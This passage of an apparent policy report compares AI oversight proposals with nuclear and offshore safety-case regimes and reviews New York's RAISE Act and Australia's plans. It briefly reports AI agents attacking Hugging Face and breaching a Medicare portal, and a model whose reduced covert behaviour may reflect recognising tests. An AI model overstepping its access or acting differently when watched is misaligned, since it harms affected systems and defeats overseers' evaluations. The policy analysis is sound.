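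The compliance audit is weaker on this point. The auditor reports to the developer, which then has 30 days to publish a summary and send officials a redacted copy. The Under Secretary can obtain an unredacted version under a separate clause, but an auditor who disagrees with the developer has no equivalent duty to report directly to the government. Extending the IVO rule to compliance audits would add very little burden.

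### Whether the state could revoke a licence

Supporters of private verification rely heavily on the government's power to revoke licences. Fathom, an organisation that promotes the idea, praised the FRONTIER Act for making competing verifiers "accountable for real-world outcomes". Under the bill, the government must revoke an IVO's licence if its plan is materially misleading, it loses its independence or its methods become obsolete. The government must also revoke the licence if models the IVO verified fall short of acceptable risk mitigation, unless the IVO had reported the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the developer failed to make.

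That exception gives an IVO a reason to report its concerns honestly, since doing so protects its licence. It may also encourage an IVO to list every possible weakness so that no one can accuse it of missing one. A report with 200 recommendations would be hard for a developer to act on and for an official to interpret. The regulations could reduce this problem by requiring IVOs to rank their concerns and say which ones make the overall risk unacceptable.

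Real-world outcomes are also a poor guide when the outcome is a rare disaster. Suppose a careless IVO's clients had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, while a careful IVO's clients had a 0.1% chance. After ten years, the careless IVO would still have about a 90% chance of a clean record (0.99¹⁰), compared with 99% for the careful one. The government would therefore have to tell them apart using smaller incidents, repeated assessments and inspections of the IVOs' own work.

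Revocation is also difficult when there are few IVOs. If one of three lost its licence, its clients would have to move to the other two, which might not have enough staff. An official could reasonably hesitate to punish an IVO if doing so left a major developer without assessment. The bill addresses this only indirectly, by requiring the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to study the market every year. The study would count licensed IVOs, examine their capacity and independence, assess barriers to entry, and recommend changes. On the timetable above, the first study would be due in July 2028, nine months before developers had to hire an IVO, which would give Congress some warning of a shortage.

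IVOs could subcontract parts of an assessment to specialists while remaining responsible for the whole. A small IVO could then hire, say, a biosecurity laboratory instead of employing every kind of expert itself. But if all the IVOs used the same few specialists, their opinions on the risks those specialists assess would not be independent, and one bad method could affect every assessment.

The licensing office also needs independence and expertise. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the Secretary of Commerce would appoint the new Under Secretary without the Senate confirmation that the department's other under secretaries require. One cabinet member could therefore choose the person who decides which IVOs may operate. The omission may be a drafting accident, since the earlier version gave most of the work to the director of CAISI. Requiring confirmation,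 or a fixed term with limits on dismissal, would make it harder for an administration to favour or punish particular verifiers.

Another weakness is that the bill would charge large developers fees to cover the cost of its registration scheme but not the supervision of IVOs. The Boeing inquiries suggest that a small government office can lose track of what a much larger private organisation is doing in its name. Congress could widen the fee to pay for engineers who can repeat an IVO's tests and challenge its reasoning. King also wants Congress to invest heavily in CAISI, which could supply trusted methods to the IVOs and the government without becoming a regulator.

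#### Work that needs secret information

Most private verifiers cannot run some tests for now because, as Gottheimer pointed out, they lack the necessary security clearances. This is a good reason to keep some government testing, but it does not rule out private verification. The United States already gives clearances to private contractors that work on weapons and intelligence, so an IVO could obtain them too, though the process can take many months and would make it harder for new organisations to enter the market. An IVO also needs no classified information for most of its work, which includes checking whether a developer ran the tests it promised, secured its weights and gave somebody the authority to stop a release.

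Government testers could examine the classified risks and give the IVO a limited finding, such as whether a model's safeguards need strengthening, without revealing the test questions. The IVO would then check whether the developer had made any needed changes. At least one person at each IVO would need enough clearance to ask what the finding meant. Otherwise, the IVO could do little more than copy it into its report.

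## What licensed operators supply in nuclear power and offshore oil

No law described so far makes a company prove its competence before it trains a frontier model. The auditors, IVOs and government testers would all examine firms that entered the business without anyone's permission. In Britain, a company that wants to run a nuclear reactor must first satisfy the state that it can manage one safely. It then asks for permission at each hazardous stage, supporting each request with a safety case that it is responsible for writing. AI companies and researchers have begun to borrow the safety case, so it matters how much its effectiveness depends on the licence.

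### From licence application to first operation

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) licenses nuclear sites in Great Britain. Under its guide for applicants, *Licensing nuclear installations* (2026), an applicant must be a company or similar corporate body. An applicant owned by a larger group must show that it will be the "controlling mind" on the site, with independent authority and responsibility, even if its parent provides the money.

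The applicant must also prove its competence as an organisation. It needs a *design authority*, a designated group that understands the reactor's design and safe limits and controls any changes to the design. The applicant can use contractors, but it must keep enough expertise to specify their work, supervise it and judge the result, which ONR calls being an "intelligent customer". This includes being able to check what the reactor's manufacturer tells it.

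ONR can check these arrangements through *shadow working*, in which the applicant operates for a period as if it already held a licence. ONR reviews how well the arrangements perform, and the applicant can correct and retest them before ONR decides. If ONR refuses the licence, the applicant has no statutory right of appeal, though it can ask a court to review the decision.

A licence normally comes with 36 standard conditions, on matters such as training, incidents, operating rules, modifications and radioactive waste. Most set a goal and let the company decide how to meet it, so this is largely management-based regulation, like SB 53. But if ONR approves a particular arrangement, the company can't change it without further approval. An unannounced revision like those Zhu found in AI companies' frameworks would breach the licence if it altered an approved arrangement.

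The licence doesn't yet allow the company to start a reactor. ONR sets *hold points*, stages that the company can't pass without permission. For a new power station, they typically work as follows:

- Before it pours the first concrete for buildings that matter to nuclear safety, the company submits a pre-construction safety report.
- Before it brings in nuclear fuel and tests the plant, it submits further safety reports that cover this work.
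- Before it starts the first chain reaction, it needs permission to begin operating.
- During the plant's life, it may need permission again for changes that could affect safety.

At each hold point, ONR assesses the safety case and gives permission if it finds the case adequate, so it has followed the design for years by the time the reactor starts. Under the American AI Security Act, by contrast, the NSA might first see a model 30 days before its release.

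### What the state has before it reads the main safety case

The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) can grant a licence, which establishes who is responsible for the site, well before the company has finished its pre-construction safety report. The licence names one company and one site, and the company can't transfer it. A new owner may need a new licence. Even if ONR revokes the licence, the company stays responsible until ONR accepts that nothing on the site poses a radiation danger. Directors and managers can be prosecuted for a safety offence that they agreed to or that resulted from their neglect, and a court can disqualify them from running companies.

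The licence's condition on organisational capability also requires the company to maintain "adequate financial and human resources" for safe operation, according to *LC 36*, ONR's guide for inspectors. The company must assess any change to its structure or staffing that may affect safety, and ONR can order it to halt the change. Inspectors look out for "salami slicing", in which a company splits a large reorganisation into small steps that each seem harmless. They don't routinely examine the company's finances, but they watch for signs of shortage such as persistent vacancies or late maintenance. A similar condition for AI developers would let a regulator stop a company from disbanding a safety team until it had shown who would do the team's work.

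Other rules ensure that there is money to pay for accidents and for closing the site. Nuclear operators have *strict liability*, so victims don't have to prove that the operator was at fault. People can bring claims for up to 30 years after a nuclear accident, and the operator must have approved insurance or other funds to pay those claims, up to legal limits. A company that builds a nuclear power station must have an approved plan to pay for dismantling it and cleaning up the site.

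Shared engineering practice comes more from the industry than from the licence. British nuclear companies compare their safety cases and discuss successes and failures in a working group, according to the Safety Directors' Forum's *SDF Safety Case Forum (SCF)*. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) publishes the principles it uses to assess safety cases. Inspectors therefore have something to compare with a company's claim that it followed normal practice for a cooling system.

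Companies also have data about failures, partly because their licences require them to record how they operate the plant and to deal properly with incidents. Suppose a reactor loses its normal cooling once in 100 years on average and has two independent backup systems, each of which fails once in 1,000 attempts. Both backups would fail when needed about once in 100 million years. An engineer can defend such a figure only with good records of how often pumps and valves fail, and only if no single event, such as a flood, can disable both systems. AI developers have no comparable records of how often their safeguards fail, and attackers look for ways to make them fail.

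Finally, a licensed operator has a lot to lose. A power reactor may run for 60 years or more, and its owner can't move it abroad if the regulator withholds permission for the next stage. This gives the owner a strong reason to keep the regulator's trust, apart from any fine.

Offshore oil works somewhat differently. A company needs a government licence to extract oil and gas, and a separate regulator must accept the platform's safety case. That acceptance works as a permit to operate.

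### Piper Alpha and the offshore regime

The British offshore regime resulted from the Piper Alpha disaster. On 6 July 1988, workers on the North Sea platform started a pump without knowing that another shift had removed its safety valve for maintenance. Gas condensate leaked and exploded, and the fire then ruptured pipelines that carried gas from neighbouring platforms. The disaster killed 167 people, many of whom had waited in the accommodation block for rescuers who could not reach them.

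Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry, and the government accepted all 106 recommendations in his November 1990 report. At the time, the Department of Energy both promoted oil production and regulated its safety. Cullen recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, take over safety regulation. He also recommended that each operator submit a safety case identifying the major hazards on its platform and explaining how it controlled them. The case would have to show that the crew could survive in a temporary refuge and then escape.

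Parliament's new rules followed in 1992, and by November 1995 the HSE had accepted a safety case for every installation. It also began to collect systematic data on oil and gas leaks, so operators could learn from small failures before one became a disaster like Piper Alpha.

#### Whether it reduced accidents

Zotov (2021) writes in *Moving From SMS to Safety Case* that the major accidents that used to recur in North Sea oil have ceased since the safety case regime began. Because such disasters are rare, a long period without one is encouraging but weak evidence that the regime works. If disasters on the scale of Piper Alpha had occurred every 25 years on average, there would be about a 37% chance of going 25 years without one even if the reforms had achieved nothing. Britain also changed the regulator, the rules and much of the equipment at around the same time, so even a clear fall in accidents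 wouldn't show how much the safety cases had contributed.

Andrew Hopkins, an Australian sociologist of industrial accidents, reports in *Explaining “Safety Case”* (2012) that the most serious study he could find was one the HSE commissioned in 2006 on a similar regime for British sites on land. The study found no direct evidence that the regime had reduced the risk of major accidents. The researchers added that they wouldn't expect to detect such an effect because the accidents are so rare.

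There is some indirect evidence that safety cases work. Hopkins cites a former Shell auditor who said that rigs in British waters had better fire protection than those in the Gulf of Mexico. He also quotes Peter Wilkinson, a former British regulator, who said that managers and most workers at hazardous sites thought safety cases had been very successful. Wilkinson believed the cases had helped companies understand hazards better and had improved the regulator's oversight. These people know the work well, but many of them helped build the system they were judging.

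Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who study safety engineering, write in *Safety Cases* that much has been published on how to structure and review safety cases but very little on whether they work. They think it is more useful to ask whether a safety case regime is better than the alternatives, and under what conditions. The evidence suggests that safety cases probably help competent operators and regulators think about hazards, but legislators can't use it to estimate how many accidents safety cases would prevent in another industry.

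### Hopkins's five conditions

Hopkins wrote his paper for American regulators after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster in the Gulf of Mexico. A presidential commission had recommended something like the North Sea approach, and he thought Americans misunderstood what it involved. In his view, a safety case regime needs all of these:

- a framework in which companies identify every major hazard and plan how to control it
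- participation by the workforce, including in writing the safety case
- a duty to make the case to a regulator, which must accept or reject it
- a competent, independent and well-funded regulator
- a general legal duty on the operator to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable

American offshore regulation already had the first element and was introducing the second, but it lacked the others. California's SB 53 is in a similar position. It requires a framework but gives employees no part in writing it. Developers do not need a regulator to accept their reasoning, and the act imposes no general duty to reduce risk. The European Union comes closer, because Article 55 imposes a duty to reduce systemic risks, but a developer can still release a model before the AI Office has judged its report.

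Hopkins warns that a regulator without enough expertise will rubber-stamp safety cases. After a case is accepted, inspectors must also visit the site to check that its controls work. They must be able to talk to company risk managers as equals, so the state has to pay them much more than regulators usually earn. The director of the American offshore agency instead planned very few government audits, because he feared that companies would leave safety to the government. His worry is reasonable, but a company that never expects an inspector has less reason to keep its safety case accurate.

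The general duty matters most when a company disputes the meaning of a rule. An explosion hit BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, and American officials later proposed further fines of $87 million, partly because the pressure-relief valves didn't meet an industry standard. BP replied that the standard was only a "recommended practice" and that existing valves at most refineries didn't meet it either. Under a general duty, a court would have asked whether BP had done everything reasonably practicable to reduce the risk, and the argument about wording would have helped BP much less. OpenAI's defence of GPT-5.3-Codex also depended on the wording of a commitment. A general duty would have shifted attention to whether the missing safeguards were reasonable precautions.

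In Britain, "reasonably practicable" means that a company must take an effective precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk. If a safeguard costs £2 million and would prevent an expected £1.5 million of harm, a simple cost-benefit test would let the company leave it out, but the British rule would probably require it. The rule is therefore stricter than the FRONTIER Act's test, which weighs benefits against risks.

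The British rule would be difficult to apply to AI, however. Hopkins explains that the HSE at first encouraged companies to calculate costs and benefits, but retreated because it was hard to estimate rare risks and put a price on lives. It came to rely more on good industry practice, which gives everyone a starting point, although a court may still find that a safer method was practicable. Frontier developers agree on much less, and a court that looked to their usual practice might find the vague commitments that SaferAI scored so poorly.

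### Safety cases that failed

A Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Leaking fuel had touched an exposed hot pipe. The aircraft had a safety case, but the people who wrote it had missed the danger.

Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, investigated the accident in the Nimrod Review of 2009. He found that the people responsible for the safety case had widely assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years. In *Zen and Safety Cases*, Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled that contractors had prepared the safety case in 2004 and 2005 and produced a large amount of paper. He called the result "paper safety" and traced the accident's deeper causes to design flaws about 30 years old.

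The Nimrod safety case completely failed one of Hopkins's conditions, because the military approved it internally at a "customer acceptance conference" and no outside regulator examined it. Independent review might have exposed the errors, although an outside regulator can still miss a danger, as happened with Boeing.

Paper safety is also a risk in industries with experienced regulators. Some offshore engineers have complained that safety cases have become too unwieldy for anyone except regulators and safety specialists. In June 2026, ONR replaced two guides on nuclear safety cases with a single one to remove "unnecessary complexity, duplication and detail", as ONR's *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026) explains. It wanted companies to return to practical documents that they use to run their sites. The new guide for inspectors, ONR's *Safety cases*, has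 an appendix on the shortcomings of the Nimrod safety case.

#### Arguing towards the answer you want

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in 2011 that safety cases can do harm because they encourage *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. A team that has to show a system is safe will tend to collect reasons to think so, and may stop looking once it has enough. A neatly written argument can then make everyone more confident than the evidence warrants.

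The same thing could easily happen with a frontier model. A team that wanted to show that a model couldn't attack a defended network might run 50 attempts, see them all fail and record the result as evidence of safety. A team that wanted to show that it could would give the model better tools, rewrite the instructions and try again. Both teams could report their tests honestly and reach different conclusions.

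Habli and colleagues argue that some objections to safety cases rest on false premises, such as the claim that companies write them only at the end of development. But they accept that confirmation bias is a credible risk. A regulator can reduce it by asking a separate team to look for flaws in the case. Haddon-Cave proposed a simpler change, renaming safety cases "Risk Cases" so that their writers would start by looking for danger. A new name might help a little, but a writer whose employer wants permission to operate would still have an incentive to argue that the system is safe.

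### Borrowing the safety case for frontier AI

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest argument for transferring safety cases to frontier AI. In its scheme, a safety case covers one model in one particular use, but must also justify the developer's safety framework. A developer that showed its model was below the framework's capability threshold would also have to explain why a model below that threshold posed an acceptable risk.

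Their sketch of a safety case has four parts. The *scope* describes the model, its safeguards and who can use it. The *objective* defines "safe enough". *Arguments* break that objective into smaller claims, and *evidence* supports each claim. The sketch sets an annual limit of 1 in 10 million on the chance that a model causes an event that kills at least 1,000 people. The developer argues that the model lacks the abilities needed to cause such an event, citing capability tests and expert judgments. The case expires when later improvements exceed a stated margin.

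Nobody could verify that limit by observation alone, because it would take about 30 million years without such an event to be 95% confident that the annual risk was below 1 in 10 million. Nuclear engineers face the same problem and solve part of it by combining the known failure rates of many components. An AI developer would have to rely much more on expert judgment. Buhl and colleagues expect early cases to use broader, qualitative objectives.

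They argue that safety cases suit an industry in which good rules are hard to write and quickly become outdated, developers know more than regulators, the risk is high, and the few companies involved can all afford the cost. Frontier AI fits most of this description. However, these criteria cover an industry's knowledge and resources, not whether its companies have already proved their competence. If a developer knows far more than its regulator, that is a reason to have the developer write the case, but also to check the developer before trusting what it writes.

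Buhl and colleagues accept that there is little empirical evidence for safety cases in any industry, and they tell decision-makers not to rely on AI safety cases until methods are more robust and reviewers have enough expertise. They also predicted that arguments based on a model's inability to cause harm would eventually stop working. This has now happened for cyberattacks with at least one model. After OpenAI found that Astra met its Critical threshold, a safety case would have had to show that safeguards would prevent serious misuse, or that the model would not cause serious harm by itself. Methods for supporting such arguments were far less developed when Buhl and colleagues wrote.

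#### The objection from safety engineers

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that AI researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" without enough of the practice. In established industries, engineers begin a safety case when they start designing a system and update it until the system is retired. Much of the AI literature uses safety cases to justify releasing a model after it has been built. An aircraft is safe to fly because of decisions its engineers made throughout its development, and a test flight without a crash is only a small part of the evidence. An AI developer that finds no dangerous behaviour in a finished model has evidence closer to that from the test flight.

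This partly revives the objection that Habli and colleagues had dismissed. By this account, proposals for AI often do treat safety cases as something to write only at the end, even if nuclear and aviation companies may not. Feakins and colleagues also criticise the reasoning in some published examples. One cites evidence for its claim that a model poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, but does not explain why that evidence is sufficient. They add that AI lacks the regulations and technical standards from which engineers in other fields derive specific safety requirements.

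The disagreement is narrower than it first appears, because Buhl and colleagues also recommend starting a safety case early and updating it after release, although they say much less about how to do it. Feakins and colleagues want developers to log hazards, try to remove each one, reduce those they can't remove, and name someone responsible for accepting the remaining risk. Developers could adopt these habits now, without a breakthrough in AI research.

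Better procedures don't make up for weak evidence, however. OpenAI and Apollo Research trained a model to reduce its covert behaviour, and Feakins and colleagues suggest that a developer might treat the behaviour that remained as residual risk. But some of the reduction may have come from the model recognising the tests, so nobody knows how much risk remained in ordinary use. A developer could record the hazard, apply the training and have a named executive accept the remaining risk, and still be badly wrong about its size.

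AI safety cases submitted to a regulator today would therefore be less reliable than nuclear ones. Buhl and colleagues suggest that the regulator could begin by collecting them without any power to block a release. That would let reviewers practise assessing safety cases and compare companies' reasoning. But a company has little reason to put effort into a document that can't affect its plans, so reviewers might mainly learn how companies write such documents. The regulator could reduce this risk by questioning the staff who built the model and repeating some of their tests.

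## What a regime needs when no operators are licensed

Before a British company starts a nuclear reactor, the regulator knows who runs the company, whether its staff understand the plant, and what inspectors may see. A country that doesn't license AI developers has to arrange these things separately. It needs:

- a rule for which firms the law covers, and a register of those firms
- a named person or entity that answers for each firm
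- minimum competence and resources
- a regulator with its own technical staff and rights of access
- enough qualified evaluators
- reach over firms based abroad

The list overlaps with Hopkins's conditions for a safety case regime, but he was writing about industries where the regulator already knew who the operators were.

New York and Australia are both starting almost from nothing. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As of early December 2026, Australia had only a plan, and most of the firms it would regulate are based abroad.

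### Which firms the law covers

A legislature can identify frontier developers by the computing power they use for training, their revenue or their spending on AI. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses computing power and revenue, with the same thresholds as California. The threshold for a frontier developer is 10^26 training operations, and a large frontier developer must also have had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Only large developers have to register and write a safety framework.

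New York first chose different tests. The version of the RAISE Act that Governor Hochul signed in December 2025 applied to companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. It also counted some cheaper models as frontier models if their developers had made them by *knowledge distillation*, which uses a large model or its answers to train a smaller one with similar abilities. Hochul signed an amendment on 27 March 2026 that brought in the revenue test, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. The final text no longer mentions distillation.

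Any single threshold will miss some dangerous developers. Suppose each of the four invented firms below has a model that could carry out a serious cyberattack. A law could set its threshold at 10^26 operations, $500 million in yearly revenue, or $1 billion in yearly spending on AI research and development.

| Invented firm | Largest training run | Yearly revenue | Yearly AI spending | Triggers that miss it |
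|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient developer | 6 × 10^25 operations | $2 billion | $3 billion | Compute |
| Research laboratory | 3 × 10^26 operations | $50 million | $4 billion | Revenue |
| Frugal seller | 2 × 10^26 operations | $900 million | $700 million | Spending |
| Copier, using distillation | 10^24 operations | $20 million | $60 million | All three |

Under the RAISE Act, the research laboratory would have to publish a basic report on each model and report serious incidents, but would not need a safety framework. The efficient developer would have no duties at all, because the revenue test applies only to firms that have already met the compute test. The European Union's lower threshold of 10^25 operations would cover that developer.

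The efficient developer is a realistic case. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, gives the example of o1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. o1-mini beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, although its training almost certainly used fewer than 10^26 operations. A few months later, the similarly small o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in both fields.

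Training compute is also hard to define. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations to train a model and 4 × 10^25 more to generate artificial training data for it. The model crosses the threshold only if the law counts the second figure. The RAISE Act counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning but doesn't mention artificial data. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise similar questions about training runs that fail and restart, and about a cheap model whose design a larger model discovered. Two states could use the same threshold and still disagree about whether it covered a particular model, and a developer near the threshold would have a reason to choose the interpretation that kept its model below it.

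Revenue is easier to measure, but a test based on it applies late. If a firm's revenue rose from $300 million in 2027 to $3 billion in 2028, the firm would not count as a large developer under the RAISE Act until January 2029. A spending test can apply earlier. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording covers a firm that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. They offer the figure only as an illustration.

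#### Regulating the firm instead of the model

Beyond a better threshold, Ball and Ramakrishnan want *entity-based regulation*, in which a company's characteristics bring it under the law and the rules then cover all of its risky activities. American financial regulation often works this way because a bank's products change quickly and a failure in its procedures can suddenly make a safe product dangerous. Drug regulation focuses on individual products, which change much more slowly.

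Some risks don't come from any one model. A spy might steal an unpublished training method, or a company might quietly abolish the committee that guarded against such theft. A company might also have a highly capable agent that lacks knowledge of dangerous biology and a weaker model that has it. Testing each model alone could give reassuring results, even though someone who combined the two models could do serious harm.

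A regulator of firms also has less need to decide when an updated model counts as new, which is a difficult question for the American AI Security Act. The regulator could instead require each company to report at regular intervals on any major new abilities it has found in its systems, and to report sooner if it is about to make a particularly risky decision.

The events of 2026 support much of this argument. OpenAI's agents could attack Hugging Face because OpenAI failed to contain a test, and a rule about the released version of a model would not have prevented that failure. New York's act and California's SB 53 already combine the two approaches, since the law covers a developer because of its model but many of the duties concern the company. Ball and Ramakrishnan think such a combination could be a sensible intermediate step.

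One objection is that a company could split its spending among subsidiaries to stay below the threshold. Banking and labour law already have ways to treat related companies as one, and with so few frontier developers the trick would be easy to spot. A harder objection to answer is that a law aimed at the largest spenders will miss small firms if dangerous abilities spread to them. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer to this, though they recommend investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure.

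A law that covered any firm meeting either the compute test or the spending test would catch every firm in the table except the copier. To cover the copier, the regulator would need the power to designate individual developers, which the European Commission has. Designations should be based on tests by the government or another outsider, because a firm that came under the law by discovering a dangerous ability itself would have a reason not to look for one.

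### A register that resembles a licence

*Large frontier developer disclosure* (New York State Senate, 2026), the registration section of New York's code, provides that "no large frontier developer may develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" in the state without filing a statement and paying its share of the regulator's costs. This resembles a licensing requirement, except that a company doesn't have to prove it can do the work safely.

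The statement must list the company's names, addresses and major owners, along with three contacts. The company must renew it every two years, or sooner if the model changes owners or other information changes materially. The state will publish a list of the companies that have filed. Its officials may ask for further information on the form, but the section gives them no power to reject a company they consider incompetent.

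The registration portal opened on 10 November, and large developers have until 1 January to register, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). A company that fails to register faces a penalty of $1,000 a day as well as its unpaid share of the costs. Over a year, the daily penalty would total $365,000, less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company that has to register. The Attorney General might also be able to seek up to $1 million for failing to submit a required document.

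The hypothetical research laboratory would have to report serious incidents to the state but would not have to register, so the officials meant to receive its reports might not know it existed. Requiring every frontier developer to file a short statement would close this gap with very little work.

A register also misses firms that don't declare themselves. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests finding them through the data centres they use. Large data centres would report big training jobs, and auditors would check the reports. In one method he describes, an auditor sends a coded challenge to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run, and the auditor learns nothing else about what the chip is computing.

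### Someone who answers for the firm

The three contacts a developer names under New York's law only have to receive inquiries, so they could all be junior lawyers. A law that replaced this part of a licence would make each developer name a senior executive with the authority to stop a training run or a release. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention a chief risk officer who reports directly to the board as a possible requirement, but they don't endorse it. The European Union's Code of Practice calls for companies to assign responsibility for managing risks, but signing it is voluntary.

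An executive's authority matters more than their title. If the executive can only advise, naming them mostly gives the company someone to blame. If no one has clear authority, the test team and the security team may each assume that the other is watching a dangerous experiment.

The law also has to settle which company is responsible. A corporate group might train models in one subsidiary, sell them through another and keep its money in a third. Britain's nuclear regulator looks for the "controlling mind" on the site. An AI law could similarly place the duties on whichever company decides when to train and release models, and make its parent liable for any penalty it can't pay. Australia's government hasn't yet said whether its plan would penalise directors or senior officers, according to a summary by the law firm Piper Alderman, *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier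 AI* (2026).

### Competence and resources

Existing AI laws do least to replace this part of a licence. The RAISE Act requires a developer's safety framework to describe how the company governs itself, but neither it nor SB 53 sets a minimum for safety staff, expertise or funds. A company could register in New York with one safety researcher and enough money to operate for six months.

Security would suit a first minimum standard because experts can describe it fairly precisely. Belfield cites a scale from RAND, an American research institute, with five levels of protection for model weights. A company at the third level could probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. According to Belfield, no AI company had reached that level in 2024. A statute could require registered firms to reach it by a certain date and a higher one later. The Australian plan would require security controls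 throughout development and deployment but doesn't yet specify how strong they must be.

Competence in evaluating models is harder to define. If a law required 50 safety researchers, a company could comply by changing the job titles of 50 engineers. It would be better to require capabilities that an inspector can check, such as having a team that can shut down a dangerous test at any hour and staff who can reproduce the company's results. The regulator could also borrow the British nuclear rule on staffing and require developers to notify it before making large cuts to those teams.

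A developer that fails still needs money to keep its model weights secure. The weights of a dangerous model are an asset that a bankrupt developer's creditors would want to sell. New York law would require a new disclosure statement for the sale but gives officials no power to object to the buyer. A rule on resources could require each developer to set aside enough money to keep its weights secure until a regulator had approved a buyer or confirmed that the developer had deleted them.

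### A regulator that can look for itself

New York's act creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. The state calls it the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, or DIGIT. The state announced the office's first full-time employee on 21 September, little more than three months before the law takes effect (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*).

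The new employee, Marc Gilman, is the deputy director responsible for the act. According to WRFA-LP's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*, department staff with experience in AI and cybersecurity were already working on the law, and more full-time staff would follow. According to Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк усиливает контроль за ИИ*, the state has budgeted $10.4 million for computer systems and a supervisory team but hasn't said how large the office will be. Even if the state spent the whole budget on staff at $200,000 each, it could employ only 52 people.

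The office will have some advantages over California's regulators. It can write rules to implement the act, including new reporting requirements. Developers that want to report on internal risks less often than every three months need its agreement, whereas in California they choose their own reasonable schedule. Developers also pay the office's costs, so its funding could grow with its work.

However, the RAISE Act doesn't allow the office to inspect a company or test a model. If a company reports in its summary that its internal models pose little risk, officials can compare the summary with earlier ones but can't demand the logs behind it. The office also can't sue a developer that breaks its framework; only the Attorney General, Letitia James, can. StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026) reports that she has set up a unit to enforce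 the state's AI laws and investigate potential harms.

A proposed second version of the act would give regulators more authority to examine how companies develop models and require audits by independent, state-licensed auditors, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026). It could also limit the computing power that AI companies use. Even a narrower amendment giving the office the right to see internal records would let it check what it now has to take on trust.

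#### How many people the state needs

A jurisdiction the size of the United States or the European Union might need hundreds of public employees to audit advanced AI, according to the best available estimate, from Stein, Gandhi and colleagues' *Public vs Private Bodies* (2024). The paper studied nine auditing regimes in fields such as aviation, medical software and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants. It found that public bodies did more of the auditing themselves where the risks were serious and uncertain, the information was sensitive, and a few firms dominated the industry.

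They also thought that examining a single threat thoroughly could take up to a dozen auditors. The European Code of Practice names four main risks, so examining one model for all of them could take up to 48 people. If three developers submitted models at the same time and the teams could not share staff, the regulator could need up to 144, plus people to read frameworks, follow up incidents and supervise private auditors. The safety unit of the European AI Office has a little more than 40 people.

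Stein and colleagues call their estimate a rough first approximation. They scaled other regulators' staffing to the size of the American AI industry, which they put at $25 billion. The industry has grown since, but a developer that doubles its sales doesn't necessarily need twice as many audits. The number of models, the depth of the tests and how much the regulator delegates probably matter more than sales.

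The mix of staff a regulator needs also depends on its work. At the US Food and Drug Administration, which examines complex products directly, more than 70% of the people on auditing teams are technical specialists. An office that mainly oversees private auditors can employ more generalists. If New York later wants to test models itself, it will need more technical specialists than an office that only receives reports.

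### Enough people to do the testing

The first version of the RAISE Act would have required a developer to determine through safety testing, before releasing a model, whether the model created an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. The final version dropped this requirement, so New York, like California, requires a developer to carry out only the tests it commits to in its own framework.

A university centre may do some of the work intended for licensed operators. Hochul announced the Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University in January, with $30 million from private donors and $25 million from the state, according to the State University of New York (SUNY, 2026). It opened in November. The Paypers, a payments news site, reports that the centre will independently evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review companies' safety frameworks.

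This is a sensible way for a small office to obtain expertise. A university can employ specialists whom the civil service would struggle to recruit, train students who later work for regulators or auditors, and publish its methods. Its staff would also depend less on developers for income than private auditors do, as long as the centre doesn't later accept money from the companies it examines.

But the centre has no right of access under the act. If a developer refuses to cooperate, the centre can test only what an ordinary customer can use, with the safeguards on. The centre may have more influence over frameworks. New York requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject, a phrase that is not in California's law. If the centre's reviewers found that a framework gave no usable detail, the Attorney General would have expert evidence for a case.

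Stein and colleagues recommend dividing the work by how dangerous and sensitive it is. Public bodies, or experts they appoint, would run tests that need deep access to a model or concern national security. Private auditors under public supervision could examine governance and most security arrangements, and run standard tests that need no special access. The state could also keep a list of accredited experts and sign contracts with them in advance, so it could add testers quickly when several models arrived at once.

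All of these plans depend on the same small group of evaluators. New York, Illinois, the European Union and Australia will want them at about the same time, and AI companies can pay them more. In its magazine's report on the government's announcement (ACS), the Australian Computer Society asked the government to set clear requirements for the people who test models and investigate incidents. Its chief executive, Prins Ralson, asked, "Where are those people in the plan?" Without them, a regulator may have the legal right to examine every model but no staff to do it.

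### Firms based abroad

Australia announced its plan on 10 November 2026, after an OpenAI agent had breached a Medicare data portal. The government wants to apply mandatory rules to every frontier AI company that wishes to operate in the country. According to Piper Alderman, companies would have to:

- keep their models secure from the start of development until after release
- look for serious risks from those models and control them
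- let independent evaluators examine the models
- tell the government quickly about incidents
- keep a published framework for safety and security
- adapt when the standards change along with the technology

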